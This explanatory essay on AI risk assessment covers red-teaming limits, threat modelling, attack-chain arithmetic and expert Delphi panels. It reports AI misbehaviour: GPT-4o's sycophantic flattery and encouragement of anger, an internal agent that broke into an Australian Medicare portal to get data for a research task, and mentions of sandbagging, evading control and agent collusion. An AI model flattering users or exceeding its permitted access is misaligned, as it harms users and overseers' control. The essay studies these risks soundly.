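On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

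OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its automated test results were generally good, but none of the automated tests that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while a sycophantic model can harm people who mean no harm. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

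OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model freely, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, though staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had good test results but a few uneasy experts, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, after watching real use for two days, OpenAI could see the problem clearly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

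Most of this was poor execution rather than a structural blind spot. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have tested for it. It has since added such tests and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

A larger user trial would not have fixed the deeper flaw. The trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with, so sycophancy raised the score. Some of the harm from sycophancy also builds up over long use, which ratings of single replies cannot measure.

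The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's release process as a whole than about red-teaming. OpenAI reserves formal red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and does not report any for this update. Free-form testing by staff was the closest equivalent, and it was the only check that found any sign of the problem.

### Small rates and large numbers

In October 2025 OpenAI published three estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress, giving them only as percentages. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used chief executive Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users to convert the first percentage into a number of people, and the other two can be converted the same way.

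| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The estimate of 560,000 covers anyone whose messages show possible signs, whatever they were using ChatGPT for, though Windows Central described them as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people counted would have been unwell anyway, and some may have got useful help.

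A tester could easily miss a situation that half a million people are in. According to OpenAI, about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so someone who read 3,000 random messages would have about a 74% chance of not seeing one.

OpenAI therefore writes difficult test cases on purpose. In a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grader found that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91%, up from 77% for the previous version. This is good evidence of improvement, but it can't show how many real people get a bad reply. If 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning got a bad reply in a given week, that would be 12,000 people.

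Counting rare events is difficult. If about 700 of every million users have signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 99% of them will find 693. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will add almost 10,000 people who have no such signs. Small changes to a detector can therefore have a big effect on the estimate, and OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

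### What drug safety adds

Drug regulators have dealt with rare and delayed harms for decades. They have an advantage over red teams because drug trials enrol people who have the disease and compare them with a control group. Even so, the trials are often too small or too short to reveal these harms. For long-term drugs that treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline recommends testing about 1,500 people in total, of whom as few as 100 need to take the drug for a full year. According to the guideline, if none of those 100 has a particular serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which follows from the rule of three.

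The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how trials can miss a harm. About 5,000 people took it in trials before US regulators approved it in 1999, and those trials showed no increase in heart attacks. A larger trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The question stayed open until a trial of about 2,600 people compared rofecoxib with a placebo for up to three years, to test whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year with rofecoxib and 0.78 with the placebo.

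Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. A team led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

This harm wasn't especially rare, at roughly one extra case for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. It was hard to detect because heart attacks are common anyway, and a doctor whose patient had one while taking rofecoxib couldn't tell whether the drug had caused it. The rule of three doesn't help either, since it applies only when a trial records no events, and any large group will have some heart attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.78% and 1.5%, researchers need about 3,400 people in each group for a year.

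Mental distress among ChatGPT users poses the same problem. People also experience distress without AI, so a company has to compare groups of users, not just count distressed ones, to learn whether the model makes things better or worse. Suppose an update raised the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%. By the same calculation, a company would need about 1.1 million users in each of two groups, one with the update and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No red team could run a comparison that large, but the two groups together would make up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A company could run it while releasing an update gradually, if it measured users' wellbeing as well as their preferences. It would also need a plan for stopping early, because the users would bear the risk.

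Drug companies must report serious side effects to regulators after approval, and regulators can demand further studies. The EU's Code of Practice asks AI companies to monitor their models after release, but Ziosi and colleagues describe current practice as largely voluntary, fragmented and poorly standardised. Companies publish little about where people use their models, and public incident databases depend on voluntary reports. The rofecoxib case suggests that better incident reporting would not be enough to detect increases in common conditions such as depression, for which controlled comparisons matter more.

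Monitoring can also improve the tests. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests. This is useful for the next model, but too late for people the previous one harmed.

### Security theatre and open-ended testing

In the best-known critique of AI red-teaming, published in early 2024, Feffer and colleagues warned that treating it as the answer to every safety concern came close to "security theater". They examined six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. Each exercise covered only a limited set of weaknesses. Crowd workers, who had 30 to 50 minutes per task, tended to pursue the harms that were easiest to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and it was often unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems.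 None of the six led a company to decide against a release.

The last point would be damning if some of those models should have stayed unreleased, but the study doesn't address that question. It also relied on public documents, so it doesn't cover decisions that companies made in private. Since then, testing has affected how companies release models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without waiting for proof of danger, which is a sensible way to use lower-bound evidence.

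The same study provides the strongest defence of red-teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A fixed test can only measure what its designer has already thought of, while a tester with an open brief can follow up anything odd. Open-ended red-teaming can therefore find hazards that nobody had anticipated, as the uneasy staff at OpenAI nearly did in April 2025.

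Companies' written commitments give this defence little support. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on whether they commit to a process for finding unknown types of risk, including through open-ended red-teaming. All twelve scored 10% or less. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 hint that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process. All twelve also scored 10% or less on feeding red-team findings into their models of how harm could occur.

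A low score doesn't prove that a company never does such work, because the scores cover only the frameworks. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, and OpenAI lists finding new risks as one purpose of its red-teaming. The tests on Fable 5's cyber safeguards were much narrower. The UK AI Security Institute could choose its own methods, but the subject was still cyberattacks, and most of the other testers worked from Anthropic's list of tasks. This design was right for checking a particular safeguard but poorly suited to discovering a new kind of harm. The same system card also reports surprising things the model did on its own initiative and problems found in pilot use, which is closer to an open search.

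Open briefs also have drawbacks. Feffer and colleagues found that vague instructions avoid steering testers towards expected problems but can produce findings with little relevance to real use. Whether the findings are relevant probably depends on how much time testers have. Two of the six exercises gave experts six or seven months, while none gave a crowd both an open brief and generous resources. A company also has to act on vague findings, and OpenAI failed to do so with GPT-4o.

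Red-teaming can only find harms that testers notice while they are testing. With an open brief and enough time, a team could find a rare failure or a type of harm that nobody had listed, but it couldn't find an effect that takes three years to appear or one that shows up only as a slightly higher rate of a common illness.

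## Threat modelling and harms without an attacker or a known pathway

Analysts do threat modelling on paper, so they can trace a harm that would take years to appear, or one that no tester could safely produce, such as the release of an engineered virus. But they have to name a source, a victim and a path between them, and for some AI harms nobody can name all three.

### Threats to a system and threats from it

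Computer security analysts use threat modelling to protect a system from outsiders. They draw the system, mark where data enters and leaves, and ask at each point what an attacker could do. STRIDE, a widely used checklist, covers six kinds of attack, including impersonating a user, tampering with data and knocking a service offline. An AI company would use it to ask whether a thief could copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or whether hidden text on a web page could hijack an agent.

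Frontier AI developers also use the term "threat modelling" for the reverse question of what harm a model could do to people outside the company. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the two questions need different tools. Security protects a system from its environment, and she thinks security threat modelling is poorly suited to safety, which protects the environment from the system. She would keep threat modelling as one part of a wider safety assessment, in which a threat is just one kind of hazard.

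The EU's Code of Practice uses "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" to avoid confusion with the cybersecurity term. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives another reason for this choice. The term "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. A team that starts by listing attackers may analyse every attack well and still miss harms that don't involve an attacker.

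### Attack trees and attack chains

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and works backwards. Suppose the goal is to read a company's email. The attacker could steal a password or exploit a flaw in the mail server, so the tree has two branches joined by "or". Stealing the password only helps if the attacker also gets past a second login check, so that branch splits again into two steps joined by "and".

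Engineers use the same diagram for accidents, with a failure at the top instead of a goal, and call it a fault tree. An event tree runs forwards, from a first event such as a burst pipe through the success or failure of each safety system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a rare disaster into smaller events whose probabilities engineers could estimate.

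An attack chain is a single path through such a tree, with the steps in order. The usual formula for its risk is:

expected harm per year = attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × damage per success

The number of attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by how many times each one tries in a year. Each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps succeeded.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applies this form to a cyberattack. The six parts of its scenario are the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probabilities of three steps, and the economic damage per attack. For one step, the researchers asked experts to assume that the attacker already had access to the model's abilities, through a jailbreak or stolen weights. The answers therefore describe a model without working safeguards. Estimating the risk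 from a protected model would also require the probability that an attacker gets such access.

### A worked example

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year and that each success does $1 million of damage. To succeed, they have to write working malware, get it into the victim's network and make the victim pay. An AI model raises the chance of success at the first step from 0.1 to 0.5. The table shows the effect for ordinary firms and for well-defended firms, which are much harder to get into.

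| Case | Malware works | Gets in | Victim pays | Successes per year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms, no AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | $20 million |
| Ordinary firms, with AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | $100 million |
| Well-defended firms, no AI | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $0.2 million |
| Well-defended firms, with AI | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 1 | $1 million |

Harm rises fivefold in both cases, because the formula multiplies the steps. But the increase is $80 million for ordinary firms and only $0.8 million for well-defended ones, where criminals still rarely get in. Even with flawless malware, the harm to well-defended firms would be just $2 million. A model that helped criminals get in would be far more dangerous, because raising that step from 0.005 to 0.5 would multiply the harm by 100.

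A developer that tests only malware writing would therefore learn how much the model helps with one step, but not whether that help matters. A developer that looks at each factor separately could also underestimate the total, because the factors multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI can help attackers: making each attack more likely to succeed, allowing more attacks, and enabling attacks on larger or better-defended victims. If a model doubled the number of attempts, each of the three probabilities and the damage per successful attack, ordinary firms would suffer 32 times as much harm.

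The accuracy of the chain's result depends on the numbers used, and many of these come from expert judgment. The factors are also often connected. For example, a criminal with better malware may choose richer victims. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45.

### From chains to capability thresholds

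A developer can use a chain to work out how capable a model may become before the developer has to act. Suppose the developer in the example will accept up to $50 million of expected harm to ordinary firms. With the other numbers fixed, expected harm reaches that level when the malware step succeeds 25% of the time. The developer then needs a test score that corresponds to a 25% success rate, and that score becomes its capability threshold.

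The same calculation shows how strong the safeguards must be. Suppose criminals who can use the model freely would succeed 50% of the time, and those whom the safeguards stop would still succeed 10% of the time. The safeguards must then stop at least 62.5% of criminals to keep the average success rate at or below 25%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method for calculations of this kind, but companies mostly don't publish them. Meta's framework, for instance, describes in words a scenario in which a model automatically breaks into a fully patched corporate network, and links it to the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as well as a professional. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve companies they scored got 10% or less for giving numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None got above 10% for numerical thresholds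 for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

A capability threshold also focuses attention on one factor, the model's capability. If three times as many criminals start using the same model, expected harm triples even though the model's test scores haven't changed. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers. These companies are applying the method poorly, because the formula already includes the number of attempts and they could update that number every month.

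### Misuse, accident and structure

Other harms do not fit easily into the formula. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides the risks into three kinds. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Structural risks arise from how AI changes the situation in which people, companies and states make decisions, even when nobody misuses it and it works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that looking only for misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before the harm and away from the conditions that made that step likely.

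One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. AI could help a country locate a rival's missile submarines, which the rival relies on to retaliate after an attack. In a crisis, a rival that fears losing them has more reason to strike first.

An analyst could turn this into a chain in which one country deploys the tracking system, the other puts its forces on high alert, a radar gives a false alarm, and somebody launches. The number of crises per year could stand in for the number of attempts. So threat modelling does not necessarily miss structural risks. But the chain is a poor summary because it covers only one of the many routes to war that the new fear makes slightly more likely.

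Chin's work also suggests that pathways can cover more than attacks. He describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether a person or an AI causes it, and whether its causes form a linear chain or interact. An AI-assisted biological attack is the simplest type in this scheme because a person causes it deliberately, with one system, through a direct series of steps. But Chin also sets out example pathways for gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He notes that companies' capability tests are not built around these.

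The form does not work in two situations, the first of which is feedback. Suppose one developer shortens its safety testing to release a model sooner, a competitor responds by shortening its own, and the first developer then cuts further. The probability of each step depends on later steps as well as earlier ones, so the analyst cannot put them in a fixed order. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks, a more flexible way to connect causes and probabilities, have a similar limit because the standard version can't contain loops. An analyst can avoid this limit by drawing a separate copy of the network for each month, but this changes the method, and somebody has to estimate how strongly each developer reacts to the other.

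The formula also fails when no single event causes the harm. Consider again the people who lose the habit of deciding for themselves by consulting a model. An analyst could count each conversation as an attempt, but no conversation does any damage worth recording, so the product is zero however many conversations take place. Entering a tiny amount of damage for each conversation would not help much, because the harm depends on how large a share of their decisions people hand over. A thousand conversations spread across a thousand people may do no harm. Even someone who used threat modelling perfectly could describe the worry in a paragraph but could not write it as an actor, a target and a sequence without losing what makes it harmful.

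Accidents fall between these cases. They often have a clear sequence of events and a clear victim, but nobody intended the harm.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

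The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal. There it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The agent didn't have the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models.

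OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The immediate damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The company apologised and said it would work with Australia on how to handle AI cyber behaviour,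 "whether malicious or unintentional" (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

This case involved no criminal. A threat model built around malicious users would have covered the right ability (hacking) and perhaps the right kind of target, but the wrong actor. It would also have put the safeguards in the wrong place, because filters that stop the public from requesting cyberattacks don't restrain an internal agent that runs without them and has an ordinary research task.

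A broader threat model could have included the breach. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling ability. Here the environment is an internal run in which the agent can reach live websites, the source is the agent itself, and the enabling ability is finding and exploiting software flaws. The steps are also easy to list: the agent needs data that the public route doesn't provide, finds a flaw, and exploits it. On Chin's dimensions, the breach is unintentional but linear, and it results from a model succeeding at something its developer did not want.

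The formula also works if the number of attempts means the number of runs in which an agent could reach the internet. When a company trains agents on a huge scale, a very unlikely event can happen repeatedly. If one run in 100 million led to a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten.

The breach therefore reflects a gap in scope, which a company can close by adding a row to its threat model. That row is easy to write with hindsight, but Jackson and colleagues warn that established cybersecurity frameworks were designed for human attackers and don't account for AI systems that act on their own. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to what it has access to. In the Medicare case, access to live websites mattered as much as hacking skill.

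### Why missing branches go unnoticed

Adding a row is easy, but a classic experiment suggests that reviewers often won't notice when one is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate what share of failures belonged to each branch. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems".

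Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the amount the first group had given to those branches, but it rose by much less.

| Branches removed | "All other problems" in the full tree | Expected after removal | Actual after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
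| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Participants restored about a sixth of what was missing in the first case and just over a quarter in the second. They spread most of the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics were also too insensitive to the missing branches, so knowing the subject wasn't enough to prevent this error.

The result may partly reflect how people read the labels. Someone who saw no branch for the starting system might reasonably have counted a faulty starter as a battery problem rather than overlooking it. This can't explain the whole result, since vandalism doesn't fit naturally under either the battery or the fuel system. The experiment also concerned estimates about cars, and a company reviewing a threat model for weeks may do better than volunteers filling in a form.

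The participants, however, knew a lot about cars and could have worked out the missing causes from memory, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways frontier AI could do harm. Jackson and colleagues draw the same contrast between frontier AI and nuclear power, where engineers can specify most failures in advance. A catch-all entry for "other risks" is weak protection, because people tend to give it too little weight even when they could name what belongs there. Koessler and Schuett recommended lists of risk types but warned that these can look more complete than they are.

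### What company frameworks cover

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed check of which branches AI companies include. The team scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. The scale for each criterion runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher assessed each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

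The median company scored 16% on risk identification, and scores ranged from 7% to 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, drawn mainly from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas that the team looked for. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they leave risks out.

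The car experiment suggests that companies that don't actively search for missing branches probably won't notice them by rereading their own frameworks, so the companies' very low scores for finding unlisted risks matter more.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, adapted its demanding criteria from nuclear power and aviation and calls them aspirational. It also helped G42 write its framework. Neither point has much effect on the low score for unlisted risks, because the documents describe no process at all for them. The study covers versions from before 2026, so it doesn't include Anthropic's February 2026 revision.

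Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, as well as the risks of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, partly because the research often lacks "clear theoretical threat models". A company that requires a clear pathway before it will study a risk may never do the work that would show whether there is one, although it is fair to doubt a risk that nobody can explain.

### OpenAI and persuasion

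OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how a company can remove a harm from its threat models. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would instead address through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

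Under its new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing its criteria, which most companies don't do, but note that it doesn't explain which criteria the excluded risks fail.

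Persuasion appears to be measurable. OpenAI had already rated models for it, and Shanghai AI Lab later tested how far models could shift opinions in conversation. The lab placed most of the 18 models it assessed in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards. It is much less certain whether such shifts in a test lead to severe harm in real life, and that uncertainty would be a reasonable justification for the change.

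The last criterion is more troubling because it in effect turns the limits of the attack-chain form into a rule about which risks count. A harm qualifies if it is fast or irreversible, so a slow harm that people could in principle repair is excluded, even if they never repair it. Persuasion may well be excluded for this reason, since a model that slightly shifted the opinions of millions of users would do no sudden damage, and each user could change their mind again.

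OpenAI's other measures don't fully replace the old category. Investigations into influence operations look for someone running a campaign, so they again require an actor. Only the behaviour rules would apply to a model that pushed opinions one way with nobody directing it. The EU has since narrowed the gap with its Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

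### The case for traceable pathways

A company has good reason to concentrate on severe harms with a clear pathway, because it can then see what to test and where to intervene. In the ransomware example, halving the success rate at any step halves the total harm, so defenders can choose the step that is cheapest to disrupt. A bank might improve its login checks, a developer might add filters to its model, and the police might make ransoms harder to collect. By contrast, when the worry is that people will lose the habit of deciding, testers have no pass mark to apply and safeguard engineers have no step to block.

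Drawing the pathway to harm is useful even without reliable probabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that doing so exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks. xAI's framework, for example, breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Outsiders can dispute a particular step more easily than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

Ziosi and colleagues agree that capability-based criteria are a poor fit for risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance alone does not reveal those risks. Forcing these risks into attack chains would produce bad chains and probably bad policy on rights. Keeping them out of threat models is therefore reasonable, provided somebody assesses them another way, but the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined rarely specify who does.

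Threat modelling is also no longer limited to human attackers. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), self-replication and undermining safeguards among the behaviours it tracks, and Google DeepMind's covers models that might use their reasoning to evade human control. In each case the model takes the attacker's place, and the developer or the public is the target.

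This extension is less developed than the original. The median company scored 6% on processes to guard against loss of control. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk for them. Shanghai AI Lab tested groups of agents that worked together to commit fraud, but gave collusion no green, yellow or red rating, because this risk can't be assessed from a single model's abilities.

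Treating the AI as the attacker also makes the risk harder to quantify. Police and insurers have years of records on how often criminals attack firms and how much they steal. There are almost no records of AI agents breaking into systems on their own initiative, so for now analysts have to ask experts for most of the probabilities in such a chain.

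## Delphi elicitation and risks that experts have not seen

When assessors have no records of past events to count, they usually ask experts for estimates. Delphi elicitation is a structured way to gather these from a group, and the results can then go into a risk matrix or into the attack chains that risk modellers build. But a panel answers only the questions it is given, and its answers are of little use if no member has grounds for them.

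### How a Delphi study works

An organiser chooses a panel and writes the questions. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser removes the names, summarises the answers, and sends the summary and the reasons back to everyone. The experts then answer again and may change their answers. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the organiser reports the median or the average, ideally with the spread.

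These rules are meant to prevent the usual problems of committees. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in person, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment. An expert who knows something the others don't can still influence them, because the panel sees the reasons as well as the numbers.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND think tank in the 1950s. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

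Researchers have since used Delphi for many questions about AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and some now use AI models to help run the process.

### The record

The standard review of the evidence is *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* by Rowe and Wright (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about as accurate in two. They did better than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, worse in one, and about the same in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods.

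In many of these studies, researchers asked students factual questions with known answers. The studies therefore test whether feedback helps people pool what they already know, and are weaker evidence about whether it helps them judge events that nobody has seen.

Long-range forecasts are a harder test, and few people wait long enough to score them. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (2011) checked a Delphi forecast about mental health care after 30 years and found that the panel had predicted 14 of 18 outcomes correctly. This is encouraging, but with only 18 outcomes, the panel's underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The panel was also forecasting changes to an existing health system, and experts forecasting an AI catastrophe have no such starting point.

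### The MIT study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a three-round Delphi study that a team including MIT researchers ran from September to November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years, first under "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and then with "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

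For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks the panel rated most severe overall.

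| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Even with safeguards, no risk fell below 5%, and environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%.

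The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, not about the risk itself, and an average can be far from what a typical expert thinks.

The three definitions of catastrophe also differ greatly in severity. Even at $1 million per life, a million deaths would amount to a $1 trillion loss, ten times the financial threshold of $100 billion. A 21% chance of catastrophe is therefore not a 21% chance of a million deaths, and some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold on the financial scale from $10 billion because some AI-related losses already exceed that every year, but "severe" still ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level.

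The choice of panel probably raised the estimates. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they said they knew, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The researchers chose the experts for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate forecasts. They note that experts in earlier studies often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did.

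The study acknowledges most of this, describing its figures as expert belief and 10% as only a reference level. It also argues that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That argument works only if the figures are roughly right, which agreement among experts cannot establish.

### Eighteen risks at 10%

Eighteen risks are rated at 10% or more, but the ratings don't determine how likely it is that at least one of the catastrophes happens, because that also depends on whether the risks tend to occur together. Suppose each of the 18 has a chance of exactly 10%. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, so the chance of at least one is 85%. If either all of them happen or none does, the chance of at least one is 10%.

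The truth is probably in between, because the risks share causes. For example, there could be a 50% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. Each risk could have a 19% chance with the race and a 1% chance without it, and otherwise be independent of the others. Each would still have a 10% chance overall.

| How the 18 risks are connected | At least one happens | Average number that happen |
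|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 1.8 |
| Share one cause, the race | 57% | 1.8 |
| Coincide perfectly | 10% | 1.8 |

An expert would give the same 18 ratings in all three cases, so better experts or more rounds would not reveal which case holds. But the difference matters to a government. If the risks are independent, it should expect a catastrophe or two and prepare for each kind. If they coincide, it will most likely see none, but in the bad case it will face all 18 at once, with the same emergency services needed everywhere. If they share a cause, slowing the race would reduce all of them.

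The MIT study did not ask about joint probabilities. It warns that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated, and that readers should not take the 18 results to imply a high probability of at least one catastrophe.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so one event could count as two catastrophes. "Competitive dynamics" is largely a cause of the other risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT risk database that supplied the categories has many overlapping entries.

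### What the questions leave out

The MIT panel was asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, in case such systems can be harmed, but none of the ten areas of harm on its severity scale covered harm to an AI. Even well-informed experts therefore had no category for it, and the instructions told them to adapt the human rights column. Their comments showed that they found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and cautioned that the low ratings do not mean the risk is unimportant.

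Unlike an attack chain, a Delphi question can cover a slow harm such as growing dependence on AI, but the severity scale can still understate it. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth of 24 risks when all the experts picked the three that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. One possible reason is that only those with relevant expertise rated its severity. The researchers also suggest that a scale built on thresholds is easier to apply to security disasters than to gradual social change.

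The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of topic. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' median answers to two questions about nearly the same thing were 69 years apart. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable.

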